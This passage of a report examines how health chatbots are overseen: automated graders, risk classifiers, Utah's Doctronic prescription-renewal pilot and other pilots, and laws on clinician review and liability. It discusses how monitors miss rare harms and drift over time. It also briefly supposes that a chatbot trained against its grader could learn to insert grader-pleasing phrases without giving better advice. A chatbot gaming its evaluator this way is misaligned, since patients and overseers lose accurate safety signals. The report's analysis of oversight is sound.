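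Even when automated graders and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they often gave different reasons. Their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of these cases. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader listed missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Developers who relied on the grader's explanation would have fixed a different problem from the one the clinician identified.

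These results may understate what the best current graders can do. Two of the three models were open models from 2024, the third was a small version of GPT-5, and older chatbots wrote many of the MedExpert answers. The researchers also had to use GPT-4.1 to construct the HealthBench verdicts, so those aren't purely clinicians' judgements. But giving the models examples of good grading made them flag more answers without making them better at telling which ones were incomplete.

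*AI Consilium* (2026) also cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders. In another comparison it cites, the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several graders helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. A service might find that its grader reliably detects whether the chatbot gave an emergency number but not whether it asked enough questions, and so leave the second check to clinicians.

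### Included Health's risk classifier

Included Health, a US virtual care company, has tried a related method with real patients. Its assistant, which runs on GPT-4, classifies each question as standard, high-risk or emergency. It answers routine questions itself and sends riskier ones to human staff. The sorting step is a risk classifier rather than a grader, because it assesses the patient's question instead of the chatbot's answer.

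Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes how the company developed the classifier with 200 past patient chats and offered the assistant to half of its patients between June and August 2025. Every day for seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read every clinical conversation. They rated 96% of responses as clinically accurate and found that the system had classified and routed 80% of questions appropriately.

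The number of standard questions that went straight to human staff fell by 65%, which frees clinicians for patients who need them. The remaining 20% of questions could have been misrouted in either direction. A routine question sent to a nurse takes a few minutes of her time, but if the chatbot treats a high-risk question as routine, the patient may come to harm.

The safeguard failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases. Included Health reports that the assistant still gave accurate guidance in those cases and directed the patients to appropriate care. The company is describing its own pilot, though in a peer-reviewed paper. If 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the running example were high-risk, the safeguard would miss 85 a month at that rate, and the assistant's answers might not always be good enough to make up for it.

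Clinicians found those missed cases only because they also read conversations that hadn't triggered the safeguard. If they had read only the high-risk and emergency tiers, the failure rate would have looked like zero. Two hundred chats also provide little evidence about rare emergencies. If one chat in 100 involves an emergency, a random sample of that size contains about two.

### Errors that graders share with chatbots

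A grader can make the same mistake as the chatbot, especially if both were trained on similar text. If most of that text predates the 2020 change to the US limit for ibuprofen in pregnancy, the chatbot may tell a woman at 24 weeks that ibuprofen is safe, and the grader may mark the answer as accurate. A criterion that states the current limit helps the grader catch this error, as long as someone updates the criterion when the guidance changes.

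Using a grader from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Grading models may also favour their own outputs, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes, and this can distort comparisons even when overall agreement with physicians looks high. Long answers can affect scores too, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted results from HealthBench Professional, a version of the test with clinicians' own queries.

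The choice of grader can change which chatbot looks safest. Ding and colleagues had three models rate how 12 systems responded to harmful requests. GPT-4o ranked OpenAI's own GPT-5 mini among the three worst, while Qwen3, a Chinese model, ranked it joint best. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. Before a hospital picks a chatbot by its automated score, clinicians should read some of the answers on which the graders differ.

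If developers train a chatbot to score well with the same grader they use to evaluate it, the chatbot may learn to add phrases that satisfy the grader's criteria, such as a routine suggestion to see a doctor, without giving better advice. Clinicians can keep a separate set of criteria that developers never use for training.

### Rare harms and drift

Overall agreement is nearly useless for measuring whether a grader catches rare harms. In the running example, a grader that called every conversation safe would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all 100 serious errors. Checking it against 500 random conversations wouldn't help much, since they probably contain no serious errors. Staff can instead test the grader on real errors from earlier audits and complaints, and on copies of conversations with planted errors, as they would to measure a clinician's sensitivity.

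An automated grader's confidence may not help identify which responses physicians should check. In *TAF-MED*, the grader reported high confidence for all 12,000 responses.

Graders can also drift, so that their scores change over time even though the quality of the answers doesn't. This can happen when the supplier updates the model or patients start asking about new topics. If the service updates its chatbot and its grader in the same week, nobody can tell from the scores which update caused a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such graders, argues that health applications need continuous monitoring, not just one evaluation.

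OpenAI reports that the rate of health responses its monitors flagged for at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. This could be a large improvement, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many flagged responses remain. A fall from 10% to 2.9% would fit the claim, as would a fall from 1% to 0.29%, and even 0.29% of a billion messages is 2.9 million. To show that the chatbot improved, OpenAI would also have to show that the monitors and the mix of questions stayed comparable.

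A service can test an automated grader for drift by keeping a few hundred conversations that clinicians have already marked and rerunning the grader on them whenever it changes. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the grader has drifted, because the conversations are the same. Clinicians need to revise their marks when medical guidance changes, or the service will count scores that follow the new guidance as errors.

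### Reading conversations with high scores

Clinicians who read only low-scoring conversations never see the serious errors the grader misses, 20 a month in the earlier example.

Having clinicians read only flagged conversations can also make the grader worse, because the only grader mistakes they can find are false alarms. Each time they correct one, the team narrows the criteria for flagging a little, and the grader flags fewer conversations, which looks like progress.

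Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of high-scoring conversations, though a small sample can easily miss rare failures. The 20 missed errors would be spread over about 95,000 high-scoring conversations, or one in every 4,750. If clinicians read 250 of these a month, they would find one of the errors about every 19 months. If the grader missed a more common fault, such as the chatbot failing to ask a necessary question in 2% of conversations, the same 250 would contain about five examples.

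Clinicians are more likely to find rarer faults if their sample concentrates on dangerous subjects. Suppose 1,000 of the high-scoring conversations concern blood thinners and contain five of the missed errors. A random sample of 250 of those conversations would have about a 76% chance of including at least one of the errors. Complaints and reports from hospitals can also point clinicians to other conversations that the grader passed.

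## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot: several layers in one system

Doctronic's pilot in Utah combines most of the forms of oversight described so far. The chatbot follows a protocol and can renew only the drugs on a vetted list. Physicians approve the first renewals before they are issued, check later ones afterward, and eventually read only a sample. Under the company's plan, a language model also grades every conversation. Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

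The company and the state signed the agreement in October 2025. Deseret News (2026) reports that the service went live in December, shortly before the public announcement on 6 January 2026.

### What the chatbot may renew and what Doctronic must report

The drug list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, including birth control pills and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic left out injectable drugs for safety but hopes to extend the list once the system has proved safe, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company drew up the list, and several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed it before the launch. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started.

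A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The chatbot then checks the pharmacy records, asks questions, and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It should escalate when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication from the drug, or when the case is too complex for its safety thresholds. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients can have a free video visit with a physician if the chatbot doesn't clear their request.

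The same article reports a $4 fee per renewal, which Doctronic said covers verifying identity and retrieving medical records. But the agreement requires the company to pay for identity verification itself.

Every month, Doctronic has to send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a report that covers:

- how many renewal requests the chatbot accepted and denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed;
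- trends that the company's physicians have noticed;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without personal details;
- complaints from users.

Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of. The agreement doesn't explain how the company would learn of such harm. The agreement includes plans for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the only patient surveys it describes are about satisfaction. If a patient is hospitalized two months after a renewal, the company may never find out.

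### The three review phases

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets out three phases:

1. **Approval in advance.** For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. **Full review afterwards.** For the next 1,000 patients, the chatbot sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision later.
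3. **Sampling.** Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Press accounts differ on what the number 250 refers to. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) counts patients, as the original agreement does, while Medical Economics reported 250 decisions in each drug class. The state has since amended the agreement, and the new rule is closer to the Medical Economics version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medicines can now leave phase one, with the Office's approval, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

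The change could greatly increase advance review. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If the state uses these classes as its groups, which the FAQ doesn't specify, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Different drugs could also be in different phases, with physicians reviewing eye-drop prescriptions afterwards while still approving every blood-thinner prescription in advance.

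A class can still qualify mainly on its safest drugs. Aspirin, for example, is in the same class as apixaban and three other prescription drugs that reduce clotting. If most of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the chatbot could start renewing apixaban without advance approval after physicians had checked only a few apixaban cases.

Accounts of the later sampling also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the Board, also describes phase two as requiring clinician review soon after each prescription. The FAQ lists no change to the sampling rates, so physicians should still be required to review every renewal in phase two and 5–10%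 in phase three.

Physicians would still have a lot of work in phase three. In the early results, the chatbot escalated 28% of requests. At that rate, 1,000 requests would produce 280 escalations and 720 renewals, and physicians would sample 36 to 72 of the renewals. They would handle roughly 316 to 352 cases instead of 1,000, most of them escalations.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the chatbot, but it doesn't set a minimum rate or any other pass mark for any phase. The Office therefore has to judge whether the results are good enough, and outsiders can't predict its decision from the agreement.

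### What the first results mean

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The published percentages have different denominators, so this table converts them into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Published percentage | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
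| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| Chatbot escalated to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician considered the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician considered it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. With 100 recommendations, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

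A second physician reviewed a recommendation only if the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician accepted the recommendation in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases per 1,000 requests. The 655 recommendations that the first physician had accepted got no second review. If we assume a second physician would have objected to 5% of those, there would have been another 33 disputed cases.

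The disputed cases seem to have been more doubtful than the rest. If the second physician had approved 91% of them, the same share that the first approved overall, the combined rate would have been about 99%, not 97%. For about 22 in every 1,000 requests, neither physician approved the chatbot's recommendation to renew.

*Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck that the State of Utah prepared for the Board, makes the stronger claim that clinicians agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other. To test this, two physicians would have to review the same random set of cases independently. Second opinions on only the disputed cases can't show how often physicians normally agree.

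The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, which can reduce its review costs once the state accepts the results. They had a reason to be careful too, since a physician's name goes on every renewal. But even a careful physician judged the case from the information the chatbot had gathered, and might not have noticed a question it failed to ask.

Pharmacy records can also miss recent changes in a patient's health, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its May 2026 memorandum. An independent evaluator could test how much this matters by comparing a random sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

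Three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its physicians disagreed with the chatbot, and rated the risk as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Those ratings don't cover cases where both the chatbot and the physician were wrong.

The figures for escalation are easier to interpret. An unnecessary escalation wastes time but is unlikely to hurt anybody if the physician responds promptly. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the state should check the newly approved cases separately, because the old results don't cover them.

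### How much safety each phase could demonstrate

If physicians found no serious errors in 250 patients, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2%, by the rule of three (3/n). Finding none in another 1,000 would give a bound of 0.3% for phase two alone. If physicians detected only 60% of serious errors, the bounds would be 2% and 0.5%.

These bounds apply to the mix of drugs that patients requested. Suppose 4% of the first 250 patients took a prescription blood thinner. Physicians would have reviewed only ten such cases, and finding no serious errors in them would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The amended rule helps because finding no serious errors in 250 reviews within a group lowers that group's bound to 1.2%.

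However, prescriptions aren't always independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the chatbot makes an error about one patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the error in all three prescriptions. The original rule avoided this problem by counting patients.

The FAQ doesn't mention a similar change to phase two. If the 1,000 patients in that phase are still counted across all drugs, a rarely used drug group could leave phase two after fewer reviews than it needed to leave phase one.

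In phase three, the bound depends on how many prescriptions the chatbot renews. If it renews 2,000 a month, physicians would read 100 to 200 of them, so a clean month would only lower the bound to between 1.5% and 3%. A clean year would lower it to between 0.125% and 0.25%, if the software and the mix of patients stayed the same.

If one in every 1,000 renewals contained a serious error, the service would make two such errors a month, and the sample would include one about every five to ten months. By then the patient might have finished a 90-day supply of the wrong drug. Sampling in phase three could show that the service had become much worse, but it would rarely help the individual patient. To protect individual patients, the pilot would depend on the protocol, the automated grader, and pharmacists or patients who notice a problem.

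### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and that medical professionals should review such proposals before launch. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override that duty.

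The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the company, and that a physician was approving every renewal. They invited the Board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, but complained that its members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting.

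The reply addresses the Board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases. If every refill requires a clinician's reassessment, phases two and three are unacceptable no matter how good the results from phase one are. The state treats the need for reassessment as a question that evidence can settle, so it can refuse to suspend the pilot now and decide later whether to reduce review.

In its May memorandum, the Office argued that ordinary care often falls short of the Board's standard. Clinicians who cover for a colleague commonly approve refill requests from a queue, with little review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met and whose records they don't have. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than a doctor who clears 40 requests between appointments, although the memorandum has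 no data on how well either catches problems.

The Office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It considered requiring access to each patient's health record or, failing that, a free video appointment. It rejected the idea because the requirement would shut out many patients, including some of the estimated 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. It instead proposed that Doctronic recommend one of the two options and record why any patient refuses.

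One of the reasons given for this softer rule is weak. According to the memorandum, health records would add little because the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also proposes blood tests for patients on apixaban and chlorthalidone, and the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. For patients on these drugs, a missing test result could change the decision.

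By the time the early results came out, the two sides had formed a joint working group. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that he didn't want "a sense that there's any kind of infighting". The Board's working group now sees proposals for new pilots before approval. In its slides, the state asks the Board for help with about 40 of them.

Other physicians remained worried. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

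### Liability terms and published criticism

The Office also reviewed Doctronic's terms of service and found clauses that could leave an injured patient with little compensation. The company disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and claimed that using its service created no doctor–patient relationship. It also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the limit for most patients would be $200.

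The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and removing the other two protections for prescription renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic, through its AI, exercises the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to a malpractice claim. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot, and the FAQ states that companies in Utah's programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The FAQ's short list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't include the revised terms, so the revisions may have been made separately or not at all.

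Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if an AI prescribing error injured a patient. She later told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled whether the company shares the signing doctor's responsibility, mainly because no one has brought the question before them. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

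TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* summarises an analysis of the Doctronic pilot that appeared in the same journal in March. The analysis credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found limited evidence from before the launch, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the top diagnosis from the company's AI matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. That study can't supply the missing evidence, because it didn't test prescription renewals and Doctronic's two founders were among its authors.

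TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a licensing system for AI tools that work like clinicians, with common standards for when they are ready to practise. Utah is considering a similar system, in which AI would complete a supervised "digital residency" after training and a federal evaluation.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The pilot still appeared to be in phase one in October 2026. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that a physician had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. If so, physicians reviewed every renewal in advance during the pilot's first year, and Utah has no results yet on renewals issued without that review.

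The state had started an independent evaluation by the time Fierce Healthcare covered the early results. The state's slides describe it as third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. The Office's FAQ is recent enough to cover pilots launched in October, but it gives no findings from the evaluation. The Office hasn't published solid evidence of benefit either. Early on, it had only anecdotes, such as patients getting help at night or in their own language, and it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

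The 12-month agreement ran until late October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension, but the state had to decide before then. In the FAQ, that decision is still open. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that the state kept the programme after the Board's protest but doesn't mention an extension, so it is unclear whether Doctronic still had permission to renew prescriptions in December.

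### How the newer pilots differ

Utah has since approved other companies under different review rules. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults. Nolla Health's software goes further than these renewal services by choosing a new treatment, but only from eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin.

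| Company | Review before the prescription goes out | Full review afterwards | Later sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion | 250 requests, over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random sample every month |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% a month |
| August | Every refill at first | In later phases | Not specified in public summaries |

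Legion's rules set the clearest pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians can disagree with the system on at most four of the first 250 requests and nine of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test, which requires 98.4% agreement. Agreement was 91% from the first physician and 97% after second opinions. A strict agreement rule rewards the company when its reviewers object less often, an incentive that independent reviewers would reduce.

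Legion's chatbot must also hand over immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. It treats fewer conditions than Doctronic's, so clinicians can write narrower rules for it.

Nolla needs fewer reviews before it can move to the next stage. If reviewers find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3%. If they find none in the next 400, the bound for the second stage is 0.75%. These bounds are easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners, because the creams' usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But a new prescription also requires a correct diagnosis, whereas a renewal starts from one that a clinician has already made.

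HealthDay reports that one physician reviews each early Nolla prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ requires two independent Utah-licensed physicians for pilots of this type. The FAQ also sets a standard of at least 95% agreement, which Doctronic's results would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted but pass after second opinions. A pilot's rules therefore need to specify how second opinions count toward agreement.

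Nolla met the Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. This addresses part of the Board's complaint about Doctronic. August also screens for suicidal thoughts and drug interactions, according to Holland & Knight. It needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human review.

For newer pilots that start treatment, the FAQ also requires companies to report a critical system failure or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians must again approve every prescription. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but doesn't automatically restore advance approval after a serious injury.

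## What the law asks of professionals, and who answers for errors

A law on health chatbots can require clinicians to approve individual outputs, help design the chatbot, monitor it in use or serve as its safety officer. In the United States, many recent rules come from state legislatures and concern mental health. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in healthcare in 2026, 29 of which had become law by July.

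| Required act | Examples | Who has to comply | Amount or quality of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a single output | Illinois, Colorado, Vermont | The clinician, with separate duties for companies | "Review and approval", mostly undefined |
| Taking part in design | Utah's law on mental health chatbots | The company, if it wants a legal defence | No minimum |
| Monitoring the chatbot in use | Utah's law, the EU AI Act | The company and, in the EU, the organisation that uses the system | No sample size |
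| Serving as named safety officer | England's standard DCB0129 | The manufacturer, which appoints a clinician | Set documents and process, no number of conversations |

None of these rules tells a service how many of its conversations clinicians must read.

### Approving single outputs

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Under the act, reprinted in the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), licensed therapists may use AI for supporting tasks such as writing notes, but keep "full responsibility" for its outputs. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it, and it may not "directly interact" with clients in therapeutic communication. The act does not specify whether a chatbot interacts directly with clients if a therapist approves every message before it is sent.

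The act also bars companies from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Individuals and companies face fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the review duties don't cover psychiatrists.

Nevada's 2025 law bars AI systems from providing mental health care. Human providers may use AI for paperwork but must check its output before relying on it, and a violation can cost up to $15,000, according to Quartz (2026). Neither Manatt Health nor Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports an amendment to the Illinois or Nevada law this year. Becker's lists five states that have since passed their own restrictions: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

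Colorado's law, in force since August 2026, is the most specific about timing. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) lets AI take part in therapeutic communication only while the professional, the AI and the client interact in real time, so reading the conversation afterwards isn't enough. A licensed therapist in Colorado therefore couldn't offer clients a chatbot monitored the way Therabot's staff monitored it, although the law exempts research under an ethics board. It also exempts many self-help and mood-tracking tools that don't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

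Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a company that offers mental health services without a professional violates consumer protection law, so the attorney general or an injured customer can sue the company. Clinicians may use AI if they review and approve "any mental health services", which could mean every reply or a whole course of treatment. A clinician who breaks the act's rules commits unprofessional conduct and can lose their licence.

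Maine also requires professionals to review AI-generated treatment plans, according to Manatt Health. Some states regulate only what a chatbot claims to be. Tennessee bars AI systems from posing as qualified mental health professionals, and Nebraska's new law bars similar claims, as Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026) reports. Such rules can prevent deception, but they don't put a clinician in charge of the chatbot's advice.

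A Texas rule for behaviour analysts, who treat problems such as self-injury in autistic children, comes closest to defining good review. Manatt Health reports that the analyst must personally check that all AI-assisted treatment material is accurate and evidence-based, and record the check in the client's file. If the AI suggests restraint or punishment, the analyst must also consider gentler alternatives, weigh benefit against harm and write down the reasons. An inspector can then check those reasons, instead of only the signature that a rule simply requiring "review" would produce.

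### California: review in place of a warning

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must disclose that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't require anyone to review the message, but if a licensed provider reads and reviews it before it goes out, neither the disclosure nor the contact instructions are required, as the law firm Duane Morris explains.

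In the test by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed each error planted in AI-drafted messages. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the exemption, that review makes the warning unnecessary. Under AB 3030, a clinic could send all of those messages without a disclaimer, so the patient would have one less reason to question them.

In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described the AB 3030 duty as existing law. AB 1979, signed on 30 September, adds to that duty. According to the bill text on GovBuddy (*AB 1979*, 2026), health facilities and doctors' offices may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that legally requires a licence. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians who use AI decision support can still exercise their own judgement. This protects a doctor's freedom to overrule the software but doesn't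 require her to check it. The ban applies to health facilities and practices, so a technology company that runs a chatbot without a clinic may fall outside it.

On the same day, the governor vetoed SB 903, which would have limited AI in psychotherapy much as Illinois does. The bill had passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Utah's filed policy

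Utah allows AI therapy chatbots and rewards companies that involve clinicians. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, requires every supplier of a generative mental health chatbot to tell users that it is AI. The law also bans the sale of their health information and restricts advertising, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Clinical oversight is optional, but a company gains a legal defence if it can prove that it did four things:

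1. It wrote and carried out a safety policy. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the company tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards, and how it responds to acute danger in real time.
2. It kept records of the underlying models, training data, privacy compliance and continuing safety work.
3. It filed the policy with the state and paid the fee.
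4. It was following every requirement in the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

This is an affirmative defence, so the company can defeat a claim by proving these facts even if the accusation is otherwise true. It applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct such as practising without a licence. It does not protect the company against a negligence suit from an injured user. The codified version in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* matches the 2025 text.

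The law sets no minimum for the therapists' involvement. A company could employ 20 therapists for a year or pay two for an afternoon, and describe either arrangement in its policy. The law also sets no minimum for the "regular, objective reviews", which the company's own staff may carry out.

The fourth condition could discourage companies from making specific promises. A company that promises to audit 1,000 conversations a month and manages only 900 in June may lose the defence for June, while one that promises "periodic review" runs little risk. The state could reduce the incentive to be vague by publishing a minimum policy.

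By far the most demanding requirement is that the company's tests must ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. To show this, the company would need to know how often human therapy causes serious harm, and then test enough conversations to show that its chatbot causes it no more often. If therapy seriously harmed one client in 1,000, an assumed figure, the company would need about 3,000 independent tests without such harm.

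### Oversight in the EU and a named officer in England

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties bind the developer and the organisation, while a clinician's personal liability still depends on national law.

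Under the Act, the amount of review an AI health system needs depends on the risk and the setting. The Act sets a specific amount for one other use, remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that gives only general health information may not count as high-risk.

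England's standard DCB0129 requires a manufacturer that supplies a health IT system to the National Health Service to appoint a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer ensures that the company follows its safety process and approves the safety case, a document setting out the evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

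The company also keeps a hazard log. For a chatbot, one entry might be "recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner". The team would record the possible harm, its severity and likelihood, the measure to prevent it, and the evidence that the measure works. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or other organisation using the system to do similar work with its own safety officer. Neither standard covers a chatbot that people find for themselves outside the health service.

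### The US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Federal law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, but the exemption doesn't cover recommendations to patients. Software for general wellness can also fall outside the device rules. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't intend ChatGPT's health service for diagnosis or treatment is therefore legally relevant, although a company's wording isn't decisive if the product does something else.

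In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared product to use a patient-facing large language model. The AI may change a dose only within limits set by the patient's own clinician. The FDA has thus accepted a form of protocol for each patient instead of requiring a clinician to approve each change. This one clearance doesn't establish a general rule for health chatbots. Manatt Health expects further FDA guidance on AI.

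Payment rules may limit how much clinicians can review, even where the FDA allows a product. ACCESS, a new Medicare programme for chronic illness, caps payment at $180 to $360 per patient per year, and Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on automation as a result. The running example assumes that a clinician's review costs $12 per conversation, so $180 would pay for 15 reviews and leave nothing for the rest of the patient's care.

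### What a clinician's name commits them to

Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a man who takes apixaban, and he has a serious bleed. One doctor may have approved the answer, another written the protocol, a pharmacist signed off the leaflet on painkillers, and a nurse audited last month's conversations.

The law is clearest for the doctor who approved the chatbot's answer. A doctor owes her patient reasonable care, and using software doesn't remove that duty. If the screen showed that he was taking the blood thinner apixaban and she still approved advice to take ibuprofen, he could bring an ordinary malpractice claim. Her employer would normally be liable too. If the company's software had hidden his list of medicines, the company would bear more of the blame, but courts have had few chances to decide how to divide it in such cases.

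The others never dealt with this patient, and the law on their duties to him is less settled. It would be fair to hold each of them to what they could check:

- **The protocol's author** vouches that the rules suit the patients in its scope. Leaving out a question about blood thinners would be her mistake. She can't vouch that the software asks the question unless she has seen it tested.
- **The pharmacist** vouches that the leaflet is accurate for the stated patients until it expires. He can't guarantee that the search will find it.
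- **The auditor** vouches that she read the sample as described and reported what she found. After 1,000 conversations without a serious error, her report should give the upper bound of 0.3% and shouldn't call the chatbot safe.

A court might draw these lines differently, so the sign-off should state exactly what the clinician checked. Otherwise the company can use the clinician's name on one leaflet to suggest that a doctor endorses the entire service. Colorado bars anyone from suggesting that a licensed psychotherapist provides or endorses an AI system's output. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI tools from using titles or phrases that imply clinical authority, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*.

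Colorado's law also states that its section on advertising doesn't make therapists liable for defects that are the developer's fault. But this clause doesn't protect a therapist who negligently approves a bad treatment plan.

### Company liability

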